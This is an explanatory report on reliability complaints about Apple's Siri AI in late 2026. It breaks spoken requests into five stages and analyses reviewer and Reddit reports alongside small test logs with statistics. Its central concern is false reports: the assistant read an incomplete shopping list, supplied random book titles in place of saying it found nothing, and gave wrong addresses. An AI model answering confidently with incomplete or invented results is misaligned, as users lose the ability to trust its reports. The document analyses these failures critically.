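# Reliability problems reported in Apple's Siri AI in late 2026, and what they mean for actions inside other companies' apps

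## Siri AI and its beta status in autumn 2026

Siri AI is the rebuilt version of Siri, the voice assistant on Apple's phones, tablets, computers and watches. It runs on large language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Apple released it to the public on 14 September 2026 with iOS 27, that year's new iPhone operating system, but still calls it a beta, a label for software its maker considers unfinished. In November, reviewers and owners complained of erratic behaviour, just as Apple began letting all developers test a way for Siri AI to act inside their apps. The relevance of the complaints to those app actions depends on which part of a request went wrong, and how often.

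### What Apple rebuilt

The older Siri mostly takes short, separate commands, such as setting a timer, calling home or turning on a lamp. Apple (2026) announced in June that the new version can also search a user's messages, emails and photos for an answer, such as a hotel confirmation number in an old email. Apple calls this ability personal context. The assistant can also use what is on the screen, so someone reading a text about a potluck dinner can ask what to bring. It can search the web and take follow-up questions, and a separate Siri app saves conversations and syncs them across the user's devices.

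Siri AI runs on Apple's own models, some on the device and others on Apple's servers. Apple used Google's Gemini models in training them, according to Engadget's *iOS 27 with Siri AI will be available on September 14* (2026), and Axios' *Apple's Siri AI is both cool and 2 years too late* attributes the whole overhaul to the two companies' partnership. However, Apple's June announcement names only Apple's models.

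Apple did not present Siri AI as an autonomous agent, a system that works through long tasks by itself. Craig Federighi, who runs Apple's software engineering, told reporters in June that it was "very early days" for such tasks, Axios reported. In *iOS and iPadOS 27*, a long review for the site MacStories, Viticci (2026) put Apple's models far behind those of the leading American labs. Viticci saw other advantages in Siri AI, which is built into the device, can draw on personal context, and can act in the apps people already use. App access is thus a large part of the case for the product, so its reliability there matters.

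### From the first promise to iOS 27.3

Apple first showed a more personal Siri in June 2024 at WWDC, its annual developer conference, and built much of the iPhone 16's launch marketing around it, according to The Keyword (2026). In one demonstration, a user asked about their mother's flight and lunch plans, and Siri compiled the answer from emails and messages. In March 2025, Apple postponed these features and began rebuilding the underlying software. Buyers sued for false advertising, and Apple agreed to settle for $250 million, according to MacRumors' *iOS 27's Biggest New Feature Has 'Beta' Label* (2026).

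The rebuilt assistant appeared under its new name on 8 June 2026. Developers could try it that day, subject to a waiting list, and a public test version followed in July. In August, MacRumors' *Siri AI Will Have a Waitlist When iOS 27 Launches* (2026) noted that some testers had waited up to a week for access. After a month of daily use, Viticci (2026), in *Siri AI and Apple's Trickle-Up Strategy*, found it much better than the old Siri at the things people already ask Siri to do, but ran into technical problems and felt the lack of support for other companies' apps.

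On 9 September Apple confirmed that Siri AI would stay in beta when the finished operating systems came out, with daily usage caps, according to AppleInsider's *Siri AI will launch in beta, complicated by daily usage caps* (2026). Apple released the systems five days later. In the headline of one announcement that day, it said Siri AI "is here"; in another announcement, it described Siri AI as "now rolling out as a beta in English".

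The first large revision was iOS 27.2, which Washenko (2026), in *Apple adds more Siri AI tools in its 27.2 system updates*, dates to 26 October. According to the release summary quoted by Tsai (2026) in *iOS 27.2 and iPadOS 27.2*, the update brought Siri AI to French, Japanese, Korean, Portuguese and Spanish, and let the assistant suggest quick actions inside Messages, such as adding something to Calendar or Reminders. Stinson (2026), in *Some iPhone Owners Say Siri AI Is Far From Intelligent Now*, an article for the technology site BGR, adds that the update improved the assistant's memory for a user's preferences and earlier conversations.

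Apple released the first beta of iOS 27.3 on 3 November. It let developers begin connecting their apps to Siri AI, according to *Siri AI opens to third-party apps in iOS 27.3 beta* (Hardy, 2026). A second beta, in mid-November, gave the assistant access to Health data and the full text of web pages open in Apple's Safari browser, according to *What's New in iOS 27.3 Beta 2* (Levytam, 2026). On 22 November, *5 iOS 27.3 changes coming to your Apple devices by 2027* (Espósito, 2026) still listed iOS 27.3 as upcoming.

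### What "beta" means here

The November complaints concern Siri AI in iOS 27 and iOS 27.2. Siri AI is labeled a beta, but both versions of iOS are finished releases that Apple offers to every owner of a compatible phone. The word "beta" has a different meaning for the iOS 27.3 betas, which are test versions of the entire operating system that people install knowing anything in them may break.

Because Siri AI is in beta, users have to opt in. They turn it on under "Siri AI (Beta)" in the settings and join a waiting list. According to iGeeksBlog, when their turn comes, the phone shows a notification and downloads the models in the background. Apple also sets daily limits on features that rely on its servers, including Siri AI, and these limits can vary with the complexity of a request and demand on the system. Under Apple's published usage terms, a feature may stop or do less once someone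 reaches a limit, until the limit resets. The same request could therefore go differently in the evening than in the morning without any change in the software, and anyone testing Siri AI for consistency would have to rule this out.

The beta label signals that the software will keep changing. A fault found in September may be gone by the end of October, so a complaint is much more useful when it includes a version number. The label doesn't indicate how often requests succeed or which tasks to keep away from the assistant. It also doesn't limit what the assistant can do, so a text sent to the wrong person has the same consequences as it would with a finished product.

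There is no sign that Apple has dropped the beta label or set a date for doing so. Apple uses the name "Siri AI (Beta)" on its support page for the new software, and Stinson wrote on 9 November that Apple had not confirmed a date for a full launch. Apple's news headlines up to mid-November don't mention an end to the beta. Espósito expected iOS 27.3 to bring further improvements to Siri AI, but that doesn't mean the update will end the beta.

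### Who can use it, and how to go back

Siri AI runs on the iPhone 15 Pro, the iPhone 15 Pro Max and later iPhones. It also runs on Macs and iPads with an M1 chip or newer, two recent versions of the iPad mini, the MacBook Neo and the Vision Pro. Recent Apple Watches can use it when paired with a suitable iPhone. Apple asks for up to 8 gigabytes of free storage on most iPhones, iPads and Macs, and up to 14 on the newest, which store a larger AI model. The device and Siri must be set to the same supported language.

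In the European Union, the assistant works on Macs and the Vision Pro but not on iPhones, iPads or watches. Apple attributes this to the Digital Markets Act, an EU law that requires the largest technology platforms to open their services to competitors. Apple argues in *Due to DMA, Siri AI delayed in EU for iOS 27* (2026) that regulators would make it give any rival assistant direct access to private data and control over other apps. It says that it proposed an intermediary program with safeguards, phased in over 18 months, and that the European Commission refused. This is only Apple's side of the dispute, but it is relevant here because Apple's case rests on the danger of letting an assistant send messages, make purchases and act across apps without the user being able to keep seeing and controlling what it does. The restriction was still in force on 26 October, according to AppleInsider's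 *Siri AI expands to five more languages* (2026). Siri AI is also unavailable in China, where Apple says it is working through regulatory requirements.

Anyone who has switched to Siri AI can switch back. According to Stinson, the user opens the settings, turns Siri off, turns it on again and chooses Siri Classic, which is iOS 27's name for the older assistant. Siri Classic keeps the basic functions but lacks the new abilities. An owner can therefore compare the two assistants by giving each the same request on the same phone.

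### Five stages of a spoken request

A spoken request to Siri can fail at any of five stages: waking the device, understanding the request, choosing an action, carrying it out, and reporting the result. A report that "Siri didn't work" could refer to any of them. Separating the stages helps locate faults, but they may not match how Apple has arranged its code. One model may well handle both understanding and choosing in a single pass.

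MacDailyNews' *Apple's Siri AI, a profoundly more capable and personal assistant* (2026) reproduces Apple's September press release, which includes an example that involves all five. A user asks what a relative suggested doing on an upcoming visit, learns that the relative wants to bake a family recipe, and has Siri add the ingredients to a grocery list.

- **Waking the device.** The user says "Hey Siri", presses the side button or swipes down from the top of the screen. If the phone misses the phrase, or another device in the room answers instead, the rest never happens.
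- **Understanding the request.** The software turns speech into words and works out what they refer to: which relative, which visit, which recipe.
- **Choosing an action.** The assistant settles on a search of Messages and Mail, then on adding items to a list in the Reminders app. It also has to fill in the details, such as the name of the list and the items that belong on it.
- **Carrying it out.** Reminders adds the items. This step can fail even when every choice before it was right, because an app can be slow, locked or faulty.
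- **Reporting the result.** The assistant tells the user, aloud or on the screen, what it found and what it did.

The user sees only the two ends of this chain. If the ingredients are missing from the list, the cause may lie in any of the first four stages, and the user cannot tell which. Small failure rates also compound. Suppose, with made-up figures, that each of the five stages works 98 times in 100 and that faults are independent of one another. The whole request then succeeds about 90 per cent of the time (0.98⁵).

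### Reliability, capability and three kinds of failure

Capability is whether an assistant can do something at all, and reliability is how consistently it does the right thing when someone repeats a request. An assistant that gets the same request wrong every time is consistent but not reliable. One success is enough to show capability, but measuring reliability requires repeating the request and counting the successes. In July, Viticci wrote that Siri AI "can often perform multiple requests in one go", such as setting several timers with one command. "Can" describes capability, while "often" is only a loose statement about reliability. "Often" may be good enough for timers, but it is too vague to act on when the request is to message an employer.

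Failures also differ in what the user believes afterward. In a **silent failure**, the assistant does nothing and gives no error message. For example, someone asks it to turn on the kitchen lights and they stay off. In a **wrong action**, the assistant does something other than what the user asked, such as texting a sister called Anna instead of a colleague with the same name. In a **false report**, the assistant misstates what it did or found. Stinson quotes a shopper who asked for the items remaining on a grocery list, heard only some of them, and discovered the omission at home.

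An error message is a mild failure because it prompts the user to do the task by hand. Users notice some silent failures almost as quickly, such as when the kitchen lights don't turn on. But if the assistant fails to save a reminder, the user finds out only after the appointment has passed. False reports are even harder to catch because they remove the reason to check, and they can hide other faults. If the assistant says it sent a message that never left the phone, the sender will wait for a reply. The cause of a false report can also come before the reporting stage. If a search retrieves only half a list, the report will be false even if the assistant accurately reads out everything it received.

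## What BGR's reviewers and iPhone owners reported in November 2026

BGR published three articles on Siri AI's faults in November 2026, on the 8th, 9th and 27th. In two, reviewers describe their own use, and the other collects complaints from Reddit. The complaints range from a watch that stays silent to a shopping list with items missing. The failures to respond are better documented, but the wrong and incomplete answers are more worrying for anyone who wants the assistant to act in other apps.

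### Silence, and the wrong device answering

*4 Of The Biggest Problems I Have With Siri AI* (Persaud, 2026) begins with requests that worked. Persaud asked the assistant to confirm the dates and place of a coming vacation, and it searched her email and answered within seconds. With the booking email open, she asked about the transfer from the airport. Siri AI found a group chat message in which a friend had confirmed that the transfer to the resort was free. When she asked, it opened a message window so she could confirm the booking with the friend.

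That sequence is demanding because the assistant had to connect an email on the screen with a message in another app and then start an action there. This is close to what Apple promised in 2024. As Persaud describes it, though, the assistant only opened the window and didn't send anything itself.

With other requests, Persaud would open Siri, see the bubble that shows it is active, speak, and get no reply. She writes that this didn't happen every time, but "it's enough to be a trend". The bubble had appeared before she spoke, so the phone was awake and the fault came at some later stage.

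A lost connection could cause such a silence. In *4 Disadvantages Of Using The New Siri (And How To Switch Back)*, published on the technology site SlashGear, Wirth (2026) tried dozens of commands on an iPhone in airplane mode, and none worked. Wirth concluded that Siri AI contacts Apple's servers even for simple requests, so a weak signal or a busy server might stop an ordinary command. The test doesn't show that this happened to Persaud. Wirth also found that turning on lights, setting reminders and adding calendar events took at least twice as long as with the old Siri, so someone who gives up early may think Siri hasn't responded when it is only slow.

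Persaud's other complaints concern the Apple Watch. David Clark, who directs Apple's software engineering for the watch, called it "the most convenient way to interact with Siri" in an interview with TechRadar. Persaud says her iPhone often answers when she addresses the watch, even if she holds the watch to her mouth and speaks quietly, and sometimes the phone answers from another room. The only fix she has found is to press and hold the Digital Crown, the dial on the side of the watch.

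Apple describes the system differently. According to its *How Siri works with multiple devices*, nearby devices communicate over Bluetooth, and the device that heard the user best or was recently raised or used responds. Under that rule, a watch at the user's mouth should usually respond, unless the user had just put down the phone. Apple suggests laying the iPhone face down to stop it from responding.

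The confusion is also older than Siri AI, as Persaud acknowledges. 9to5Mac (2018) described an Apple Watch that picked up requests meant for a HomePod, Apple's smart speaker. In January 2026, a user complained that an iPhone 13 was taking requests meant for a laptop, in the Apple support forum thread *Hey Siri activates on iPhone instead of MacBook* (2026). The iPhone 13 cannot run Siri AI. The new language models are therefore unlikely to have caused this fault, although they haven't fixed it either.

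The watch sometimes ignored Persaud even when her iPhone was "nowhere in sight". This may be a limit of the design, because Siri AI on the watch relies on a nearby iPhone for processing, according to MacRumors' *Siri AI Comes to Apple Watch in watchOS 27 Beta 3* (2026). If Persaud had left the phone at home, the watch may have been unable to process her requests, but if the phone was in her bag, the failure to respond was a fault. In either case she should have received an error message, which the software does have. *Siri is broken* (davep, 2026), a programmer's blog post written ten days after the public release, reports that the watch sometimes said the main device wasn't available.

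Before the upgrade, timers and reminders on davep's watch had been almost instant. Afterward they took about 20 seconds at best and failed more often than not. 9to5Mac's *We need to talk about Siri AI for Apple Watch* described the same trouble in the July and August test versions, calling the assistant "remarkably unusable" and advising cooks to subtract at least 30 seconds from any timer. The reviewer found "a night-and-day difference" in the eighth test version, shortly before the public release, but a reader with an Apple Watch Ultra 2 replied that the latest beta hadn't fixed the slowness. The improvement evidently didn't reach everyone, since davep and Persaud both reported their problems later.

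Persaud's verdict on Siri AI is "Still not as good as Gemini, but getting there". On a Pixel Watch 5 and a Pixel 11 Pro, she found that Google's Gemini usually picked the right device and rarely failed to wake. That comparison also depends on the microphones and the software that listens for the wake phrase, so it is weak evidence about which assistant understands requests better. TechRadar's *I compared Siri AI to Gemini on Android* preferred Siri AI because every way of opening it leads to the same assistant. On a Pixel phone, the reviewer had to change the power button's function and then switch on the microphone before speaking to Gemini.

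### The incomplete shopping list

The day after Persaud's article, Stinson published the complaints from Reddit. The most detailed is from the grocery shopper, who asked the assistant to mark certain things off the list, which it did, and then asked for the remaining items. At home, the shopper discovered that the answer was incomplete and tried again: "I tested it over and over and it gave the same half-right response."

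The assistant marked items off the shopper's list but failed to read the full list aloud, although reading might seem less risky because it changes nothing. It may have retrieved only part of the list, which would be a fault in carrying out the request, or retrieved everything and shortened the answer, which would be a fault in reporting the result. It might also have read an old copy. The shopper could narrow this down by asking Siri Classic for the same list, since a complete answer there would mean the list itself was not the problem.

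This failure is more serious than the silences Persaud encountered. She notices those at once, but someone who doesn't remember every item on a shopping list can't tell half of it from the whole when it is read aloud. The assistant had also just marked off the right items, which was a reason to trust it, and asking again produced the same answer. Only looking at the list would have exposed the gap, and the assistant is meant to make that unnecessary.

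The consequences are worse if the assistant acts on its own incomplete answer. Suppose a shopper asks it to order everything left on the list through a grocery app. The same omission would then produce an incomplete order even though the app worked perfectly, and an accurate confirmation of that order would not reveal the missing items.

Stinson gives much less evidence for the other examples. Owners complained that Siri AI didn't turn on lights, didn't read messages unless they unlocked the iPhone, and didn't register commands in particular accents. The article links to a single Reddit comment for all three and doesn't quote the owners, so it is hard to know whether the lights came on late, stayed off with an error message, or stayed off without one. A light command can also fail because of the lamp or the home network, even when Siri AI works correctly.

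The complaint about locked phones may describe a deliberate security limit. A phone that read messages aloud while locked would read them to anyone who picked it up. On the Mac, an "Allow Siri when locked" setting lets the owner choose whether Siri works from a locked screen. If Apple blocks the iPhone request on purpose, Siri should ask the owner to unlock the phone, because an owner who gets no response can't tell whether the limit is intentional.

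Trouble with accents, like the mix-up between devices, is an old complaint about Siri. It arises mainly when Siri tries to understand the request, although a phone can also fail earlier by not waking to an accented "Hey Siri". Siri AI worked only in English until 26 October, which may have made the problem worse for some owners who would rather have spoken French or Spanish. The update to iOS 27.2 gave them another option, but it wouldn't help a native English speaker whose accent the assistant handles badly.

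### Random book titles and endless thinking

Adorno (2026) lists Siri AI first in *These Are The 5 Most Annoying Things About iOS 27*. Adorno calls it great when it works but writes that "most of the time, it's just guessing information, getting data wrong". Adorno also reports that it struggles to find things even in Apple's own apps, including Messages, Notes and Calendar.

Adorno's main example was a request to recall a conversation with a friend about books. The conversation was fairly recent and was in Messages, but Siri AI suggested completely random titles. The search may have found the wrong conversation, or it may have found nothing and the language model made up a plausible answer. The user hears the same thing either way, but Apple would have to repair the search in the first case and get the assistant to say it found nothing in the second.

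A missing or unindexed conversation could explain the failed search, since Adorno also complained about indexing and messages. An iPhone indexes its contents so that features such as Siri can search them. Adorno's devices repeated this indexing after several iOS 27 updates, sometimes taking days, according to the summary in *5 найбільш дратівливих проблем iOS 27, на які скаржаться користувачі* (2026), from the Ukrainian news outlet 24 Канал. The summary also lists messages that reach an iPhone but never appear on an iPad, and old messages that don't load. A missing or unindexed conversation wouldn't excuse the random titles, because an assistant can report that it found nothing.

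Adorno noticed the error because he still remembered the conversation. People usually ask such questions about things they have forgotten, so they can miss a wrong title. They can also miss the errors Adorno reported in Visual Intelligence, Apple's feature for getting information about whatever the camera or screen shows. Adorno complained that it tends to get addresses "completely wrong", and users who ask for an address usually don't already know it.

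Like Persaud, Adorno reports that Siri AI sometimes didn't respond, either because Apple's server was down or because the assistant would "just keep thinking, thinking, thinking." Adorno writes that a clear failure message would at least show when to try something else. Siri AI does sometimes give one. In *Siri AI broken*, a thread on Apple's developer forum from the test period, a user who asked for the date of the next Friday the 13th kept getting the reply "Uh oh, something went wrong."

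### Where each request went wrong

The table lists each complaint with the kind of failure and the stage, out of the five in a spoken request, where it occurred. The stage is uncertain for several complaints because the owners saw only the result.

| Complaint | Source | Likely stage | Kind of failure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No reply, although Siri was visibly active | Persaud | Any stage after waking | Silent failure |
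| iPhone answers in place of the watch | Persaud | Waking | Wrong device; the request may still succeed |
| Watch doesn't respond | Persaud | Waking, or the link to the iPhone | Silent failure |
| Shopping list with items missing | Stinson | Carrying out or reporting | False report |
| Lights stay off | Stinson | Any stage | Silent failure, if no error message appeared |
| Messages unread while the phone is locked | Stinson | Carrying out | Possibly a deliberate refusal |
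| Trouble with some accents | Stinson | Understanding, perhaps waking | Unclear |
| Random book titles | Adorno | Carrying out or reporting | False report |
| Wrong addresses from Visual Intelligence | Adorno | Understanding the image, or the search | False report |
| Endless thinking | Adorno | Any stage after waking | Silent failure |

The false reports all involve finding information. None of these complaints describes a wrong action in the strict sense, such as a text to the wrong person or a deleted appointment, and the one change to a user's data that they mention, marking items off the shopping list, went as the shopper wanted. This is only mildly encouraging for app actions, because many of them begin with a search for the right contact, booking or list, and an error in that search can make the action go wrong.

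The waking failures matter least for other companies' apps, because no app receives a command if the watch never wakes. A silence later in the process matters more, because the user may not know whether the assistant stopped before acting or acted and then failed to report it. Repeating the request does no harm if it was to turn on a light, but it could send money or place an order twice.

### How much the complaints can prove

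A report like the shopper's can establish that a failure exists. If the description is accurate, Siri AI gave at least one person an incomplete list, however many other requests succeeded. Some reports also show that a failure recurs. The silences Persaud reported came and went, which suggests an intermittent cause such as a connection problem or a busy server. The shopping list was wrong every time the shopper tried it, which suggests a persistent cause.

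If, for example, the assistant dropped items at random on half of all attempts, it would fail five times in a row only about 3 per cent of the time (0.5⁵), so a run like that would point to something fixed about the list or the software. But this assumes that the attempts are independent. Siri AI keeps track of a conversation, so if the shopper repeated the question in the same conversation, the assistant may have repeated its earlier answer. A better test would start a new conversation each time.

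The complaints cannot show how often Siri AI fails, because nobody counted the requests that succeeded. Suppose a million people each make ten requests a day. If one request in 10,000 fails, there will be 1,000 failures a day, compared with a million if one in ten fails. Either number could fill a Reddit thread with similar complaints, although the assistant would be very reliable in the first case and too unreliable to be much use in the second.

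People with a grievance are also more likely to post. The shopper's complaint comes from a Reddit thread titled, judging by its URL, "Siri AI absolutely sucks after the public release", which is unlikely to attract satisfied owners. BGR's choice of subjects adds to this effect. Tags in the code of all three of its pages list social media as the source of the idea, and a writer who sets out to list four problems or five annoyances has to find that many. The failures are no less real, but the number of complaints is a poor guide to how often they happen.

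The reviewers disagree about how often Siri AI fails. Adorno says it is wrong or unreliable "most of the time", while Persaud calls it a noticeable improvement with "some hiccups". Pogue (2026), in *A Day in the Life of Siri AI*, tested it 125 times in September and was impressed. They used different phones, asked for different things and wrote weeks apart, so all three could be describing their own experience accurately.

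A success rate did become public for an earlier version. Willison (2025) quotes a March 2025 report that the features Apple had just delayed worked properly only two-thirds to 80 per cent of the time, which Willison considered unacceptable in a consumer product. Apple has since rebuilt the software, so this rate cannot replace the missing figure for the current version, but it does show that Apple was measuring reliability.

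Several reports agree that Siri AI sometimes doesn't respond, so that finding is well supported, and the agreement partly makes up for the missing numbers. Persaud, Adorno and davep separately describe requests that got no response, and 9to5Mac had the same problem on the watch before the release. Wirth's account of slow replies is consistent with these reports, although SlashGear and BGR belong to the same company, Static Media.

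The incomplete list is the most worrying case in the three articles and has the weakest support. It rests on one anonymous post that omits the software version, the phone model and the name of the list app. In July, eWeek's *Siri AI Lands in the watchOS 27 Public Beta* (2026) reported that early testing on the watch had found slow responses and incomplete answers. The random titles Adorno received were also a confident wrong answer. Neither is quite the same fault, but together they make it more likely that the shopper found a real weakness. Complaints are also most likely to undercount false reports by Siri AI, because owners notice a silent watch but may never discover a missing item.

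### Apple's response and later updates

Apple doesn't appear to have replied publicly to the three articles. 24 Канал notes that Apple hasn't confirmed the repeated indexing as a widespread problem.

The latest finished update, iOS 27.2, came out before any of the articles. Stinson takes it as a sign that Apple is working on the assistant, but the announced changes don't include fixes for incomplete lists, unanswered requests or confusion between devices. Some of the Reddit complaints may describe an earlier version, since the quotations don't include version numbers, but Adorno was still complaining a month after the update.

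Adorno hopes iOS 27.3 will fix some of the problems, but some testers of its beta had complained of repeated indexing too, according to 24 Канал.

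## What longer trials and counted tests found

The November complaints leave out the requests that worked. Two writers, David Pogue and Allison Sheridan, recorded both successes and failures in September and October 2026, and others described weeks of daily use. Most of them thought Siri AI was much better than the old Siri at finding things, but several found it slower at short commands such as pausing audio or opening a garage door.

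### Pogue's 125 requests

David Pogue, a technology journalist, had used the test versions of Siri AI all summer. When the finished version came out, he gave it 125 requests to see "how often it gets things right", according to the passage quoted in Six Colors' *David Pogue tests Siri AI* (2026). The requests ranged from "What's my driver's license number?" to "What are people waiting on me for?"

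The first request is much easier to score than the second, because the license number has one right answer and the user can check it against the card. For the second request, the assistant has to search messages and emails for unanswered questions and decide which of them count. If it returns four items, the user must reread the inbox to learn whether there was a fifth, the same problem as with the half-read shopping list. A success rate that combines both kinds of request depends heavily on how carefully the tester checked the second kind.

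Pogue also picked the requests himself, after months of practice, and partly to teach readers what to try. Christoffel (2026), in *Here are 100+ things Siri AI can do on your iPhone*, recommended the list for that reason. A list meant for teaching needs variety, so an unusual request counts as much as a daily one. Most owners probably set many timers for each time they ask who is waiting on them, so their success rate could be well above or below the rate on Pogue's list.

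Reviewers often tested the older Siri with less realistic questions than Pogue's two examples, which both concern the user's own affairs. *Siri Will Never Win the Super Bowl* criticizes John Gruber, an Apple commentator, for asking Siri who won a 2004 high school basketball championship in North Dakota, because hardly anyone uses an assistant that way.

In 2018 Loup Ventures, an investment firm, asked four assistants 800 questions each and scored them separately on understanding the question and answering it correctly, as MacRumors (2018) reported. Siri understood 99 per cent of the questions but answered only 78.5 per cent correctly, so nearly all its failures came after it had understood the words. In a similar test in April 2017, it had answered 66.1 per cent correctly. With 800 questions in each test, chance alone is very unlikely to explain the 12-point rise.

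Jason Snell's Six Colors post mentions "a few failures" in Pogue's test without giving a number. Snell thinks they show where Apple should focus, especially on connecting Siri AI to more apps, including Health. An assistant without access to Health data will fail every time it is asked about that data, and Apple can fix this by granting access, as it did in the second iOS 27.3 beta. Such failures are limits of capability and are little guide to how reliably the assistant does what it can do.

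Snell was favourable overall, saying Siri AI "really works" and is "quite good", though not perfect. His remaining difficulty was remembering to use it after years of training himself not to.

### Fourteen requests in one day

On 28 September, Pogue published an extract from his request history. The Siri app keeps this history automatically, so it includes failures as well as successes, and any owner could compile the same kind of record. Pogue chose a "hectic 24-hour period" to show the assistant's potential, so Siri probably performed better that day than it usually does.

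The log contains 14 requests from Wednesday evening to dinner on Thursday. Seven were searches of Pogue's own data. While packing, he asked his watch what time his flight was, and at a hotel desk he asked for his loyalty number with people waiting behind him. He also asked which barbecue restaurant he had visited on his last trip to Austin, which Siri AI identified from his photos. Four were for public information, such as the date of a university's family weekend and the length of a drive with a stop on the way. The other three were actions: splitting a restaurant bill from a photograph, correcting a word in a text, and sending a picture to his wife.

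Two of the 14 failed. When Pogue asked for the photo of himself with Tim Cook, whom he had never labelled in his photo library, Siri AI replied that it couldn't find any. A second request, for photos of himself at Apple Park, worked. This failure was fairly harmless because Pogue knew the search had found nothing and could try other words, whereas Adorno got random book titles with no warning of a failure.

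The second failure took longer to notice. Pogue left a panel hungry and asked for the closest food of any kind. Siri AI named a Farmer's Fridge about 450 feet away and showed a map. He ran there in 98-degree heat and found a vending machine inside a locked federal building. The distance may have been accurate, and a tester who checked only the map would have passed the answer, but Pogue judged it by whether he could get food.

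Applying the same strictness to other answers could lower the score. Pogue says he later found the photo behind the barbecue answer, but he doesn't describe checking the bill or the loyalty number. Any error he missed would count as a success.

The log also contains no requests for timers, reminders, lights or music, the commands other owners said had become worse. Only one request, the picture for his wife, involved sending anything to another person. After the question about the family weekend, the assistant only offered to add the dates to his calendar. The day is therefore good evidence of how well the assistant searches, but it provides little evidence about how reliably it carries out actions.

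### How much luck is in a score

A score from a small test depends partly on luck. Statisticians express this with a 95 per cent confidence interval, a range calculated in such a way that, if many people ran the same test, about 95 in 100 of their ranges would contain the true rate. A standard version for counts is the Wilson interval. If a share *p* of *n* attempts succeeded, it runs between the two values of

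(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) ÷ (1 + *z*²/*n*), where *z* = 1.96.

In the log, 12 of 14 requests succeeded, or 86 per cent, with an interval of 60 to 96 per cent. If the vending machine counts as a correct answer, the rate is 93 per cent, with an interval of 69 to 99 per cent.

Both ranges are too wide to be very useful. The features that Apple delayed in March 2025 worked properly at most 80 per cent of the time, according to the report quoted by Willison (2025) in *Apple's Siri Chief Calls AI Delays Ugly and Embarrassing, Promises Fixes*. An assistant with an 80 per cent success rate would get at least 12 of 14 requests right about 45 per cent of the time, so one good day like Pogue's isn't enough to distinguish the current assistant from the one that Apple judged unfit to release.

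A test of 125 requests estimates the failure rate much more precisely. "A few failures" could mean several numbers, so the table gives the interval for three possible counts.

| Failures in 125 requests | Success rate | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 96% | 91 to 98% |
| 10 | 92% | 86 to 96% |
| 20 | 84% | 77 to 89% |

With 16 failures or fewer, the whole interval would lie above 80 per cent. Pogue's test was therefore large enough to show a clear improvement on that level, at least for the requests on his list, though Apple presumably tested different ones. But it was too small to show that failures are rare, because even a perfect score would be consistent with a true failure rate of nearly 3 per cent, or about two failures a week for someone who makes ten requests a day.

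These intervals account only for chance. They are valid only if the tester drew the requests at random from those people actually make, and if each result was independent of the others. Pogue's test met neither condition, and every request came from the same person, using the same accounts and data.

Error rates could differ greatly between owners. In the developer forum thread *Siri AI broken*, the user who couldn't get the date of the next Friday the 13th had already restarted the device and checked the network. A second user had had the same problem since the first beta. If a few owners get errors on most requests and the rest get hardly any, 125 requests by one person mainly show which group that person is in. One request each from 125 owners would better show how well Siri AI works for the public.

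### Why one attempt per request measures breadth

Two assistants can each succeed 90 per cent of the time but fail in different ways. One always fails at the same tenth of requests and always succeeds at the rest. The other has a one-in-ten chance of failing at any request. If a tester tries 125 requests once each, both will fail at 12 or 13 on average, so the scores won't distinguish them.

A second run through the list would distinguish the predictable assistant from the erratic one. The predictable assistant would fail at the same requests as before, while the erratic one would fail at a mostly different set. For the erratic assistant, about 22 of the 125 requests would work on one run and fail on the other (125 × 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 22.5).

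An owner can learn to avoid the predictable assistant's weak spots, but can't anticipate when the erratic one will fail. If each attempt has a 90 per cent chance of success, a request made once a day would succeed on all seven days of a week only about 48 per cent of the time (0.9⁷). Experiments on AI agents therefore often report repeat-trial success, the chance that all of several attempts at a task succeed.

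Trying each request once therefore measures breadth, meaning how much of a varied list the assistant can handle. Pogue's test is good evidence that Siri AI's breadth is large, but it provides almost no evidence about consistency, because measuring that requires repeating the same requests.

Siri AI seems to have both repeatable and intermittent faults. The shopping list and the Friday the 13th question failed the same way on every attempt. But Persaud complained of "inconsistent bugs", and so did a podcaster who gives the assistant the same few commands on every walk.

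### The same commands on every walk

That podcaster is Allison Sheridan, who blogs as podfeet. On 30 October she published *Siri Successes and Failures* (podfeet, 2026), which she expects to be the first of a series of notes on the assistant.

Her searches went very well. While recording a video about an app called Blip, she asked whether she had ever donated to it. Within a second or two, Siri AI found a thank-you email from July 2025 and a completed reminder to make the donation. When she asked about the delivery of two Apple HomeViews, it told her the order was for store pickup, gave a 15-minute window on 13 November, and linked to the email. On another day, she called a Las Vegas hotel to change a booking, and her iPhone displayed the confirmation number from her email while the call was still ringing.

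The links and dates make a false report easier to catch, because a user can check an answer against the email it cites in a few seconds. Several of the answers in Pogue's log also cited a source.

However, podfeet found that the new Siri had become "very hit or miss" on walks. While listening to podcasts, she asks it for reminders to look things up at home. It usually sets the reminder, but sometimes it tells her to unlock her iPhone first. She is wearing an unlocked Apple Watch every time and can't find a pattern.

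One of the complaints BGR collected was that Siri AI wouldn't read messages while the phone was locked. A deliberate security rule could explain that, but it doesn't explain podfeet's case well, because such a rule should apply every time or depend on something the owner can see.

She also sends messages through Telegram, another company's messaging app. Most attempts work, but Siri AI had recently begun to answer some with "I'm sorry, but I can't send a Telegram." She wonders whether it is interpreting the word as the old kind of telegram. Since most messages are sent, the assistant plainly has a connection to the app, unlike in the failures Snell noticed in Pogue's test, where the connection was missing. The refusals also predate the new app actions, which Apple opened to all developers only on 3 November, so these messages must use an older connection. Sending them is still the closest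 thing in these records to an action in a third-party app, and it worked inconsistently.

"Most of the time" could mean 60 per cent or 95 per cent. If one reminder in ten failed and podfeet asked for five on each walk, she would get at least one refusal on about 41 per cent of her walks (1 − 0.9⁵), enough to make the assistant feel unreliable. Both kinds of refusal at least come with a message, so she knows that the reminder or the text doesn't exist.

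She ran into several other faults. When she opened Siri AI with a keyboard shortcut while there was text on the clipboard, TextExpander, a program that turns abbreviations into longer phrases, pasted the clipboard text instead of the phrase. Podfeet was "98% certain" that Siri was to blame but hadn't yet heard back from TextExpander. Choosing an old conversation in the Siri app also sometimes opened another program's windows, which a second person, Pat Dengler, reproduced. That second fault disappeared with macOS 27.2, the Mac counterpart of iOS 27.2. It is one of the few Siri AI faults that someone else has independently confirmed and that ended in a known version.

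### Slow responses to short commands

The clearest case of a short command getting worse is the one Podfeet uses to open her garage door. As she nears home, she presses the dial on her watch and asks Siri to open the door, which used to take a few seconds. With Siri AI, she has to keep the dial pressed for a full second after speaking, or the watch doesn't register the command. It then takes another 5 to 10 seconds to pass the command to HomeKit, Apple's system for controlling household devices.

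Heer (2026) makes a similar complaint in *Siri A.I. Is the Real Deal*, an otherwise favourable post. Heer calls the assistant "*really* capable" but finds that it takes several seconds to pause audio, which ought to be instant. Heer isn't sure the old Siri did it instantly, but remembers it being at least a little faster.

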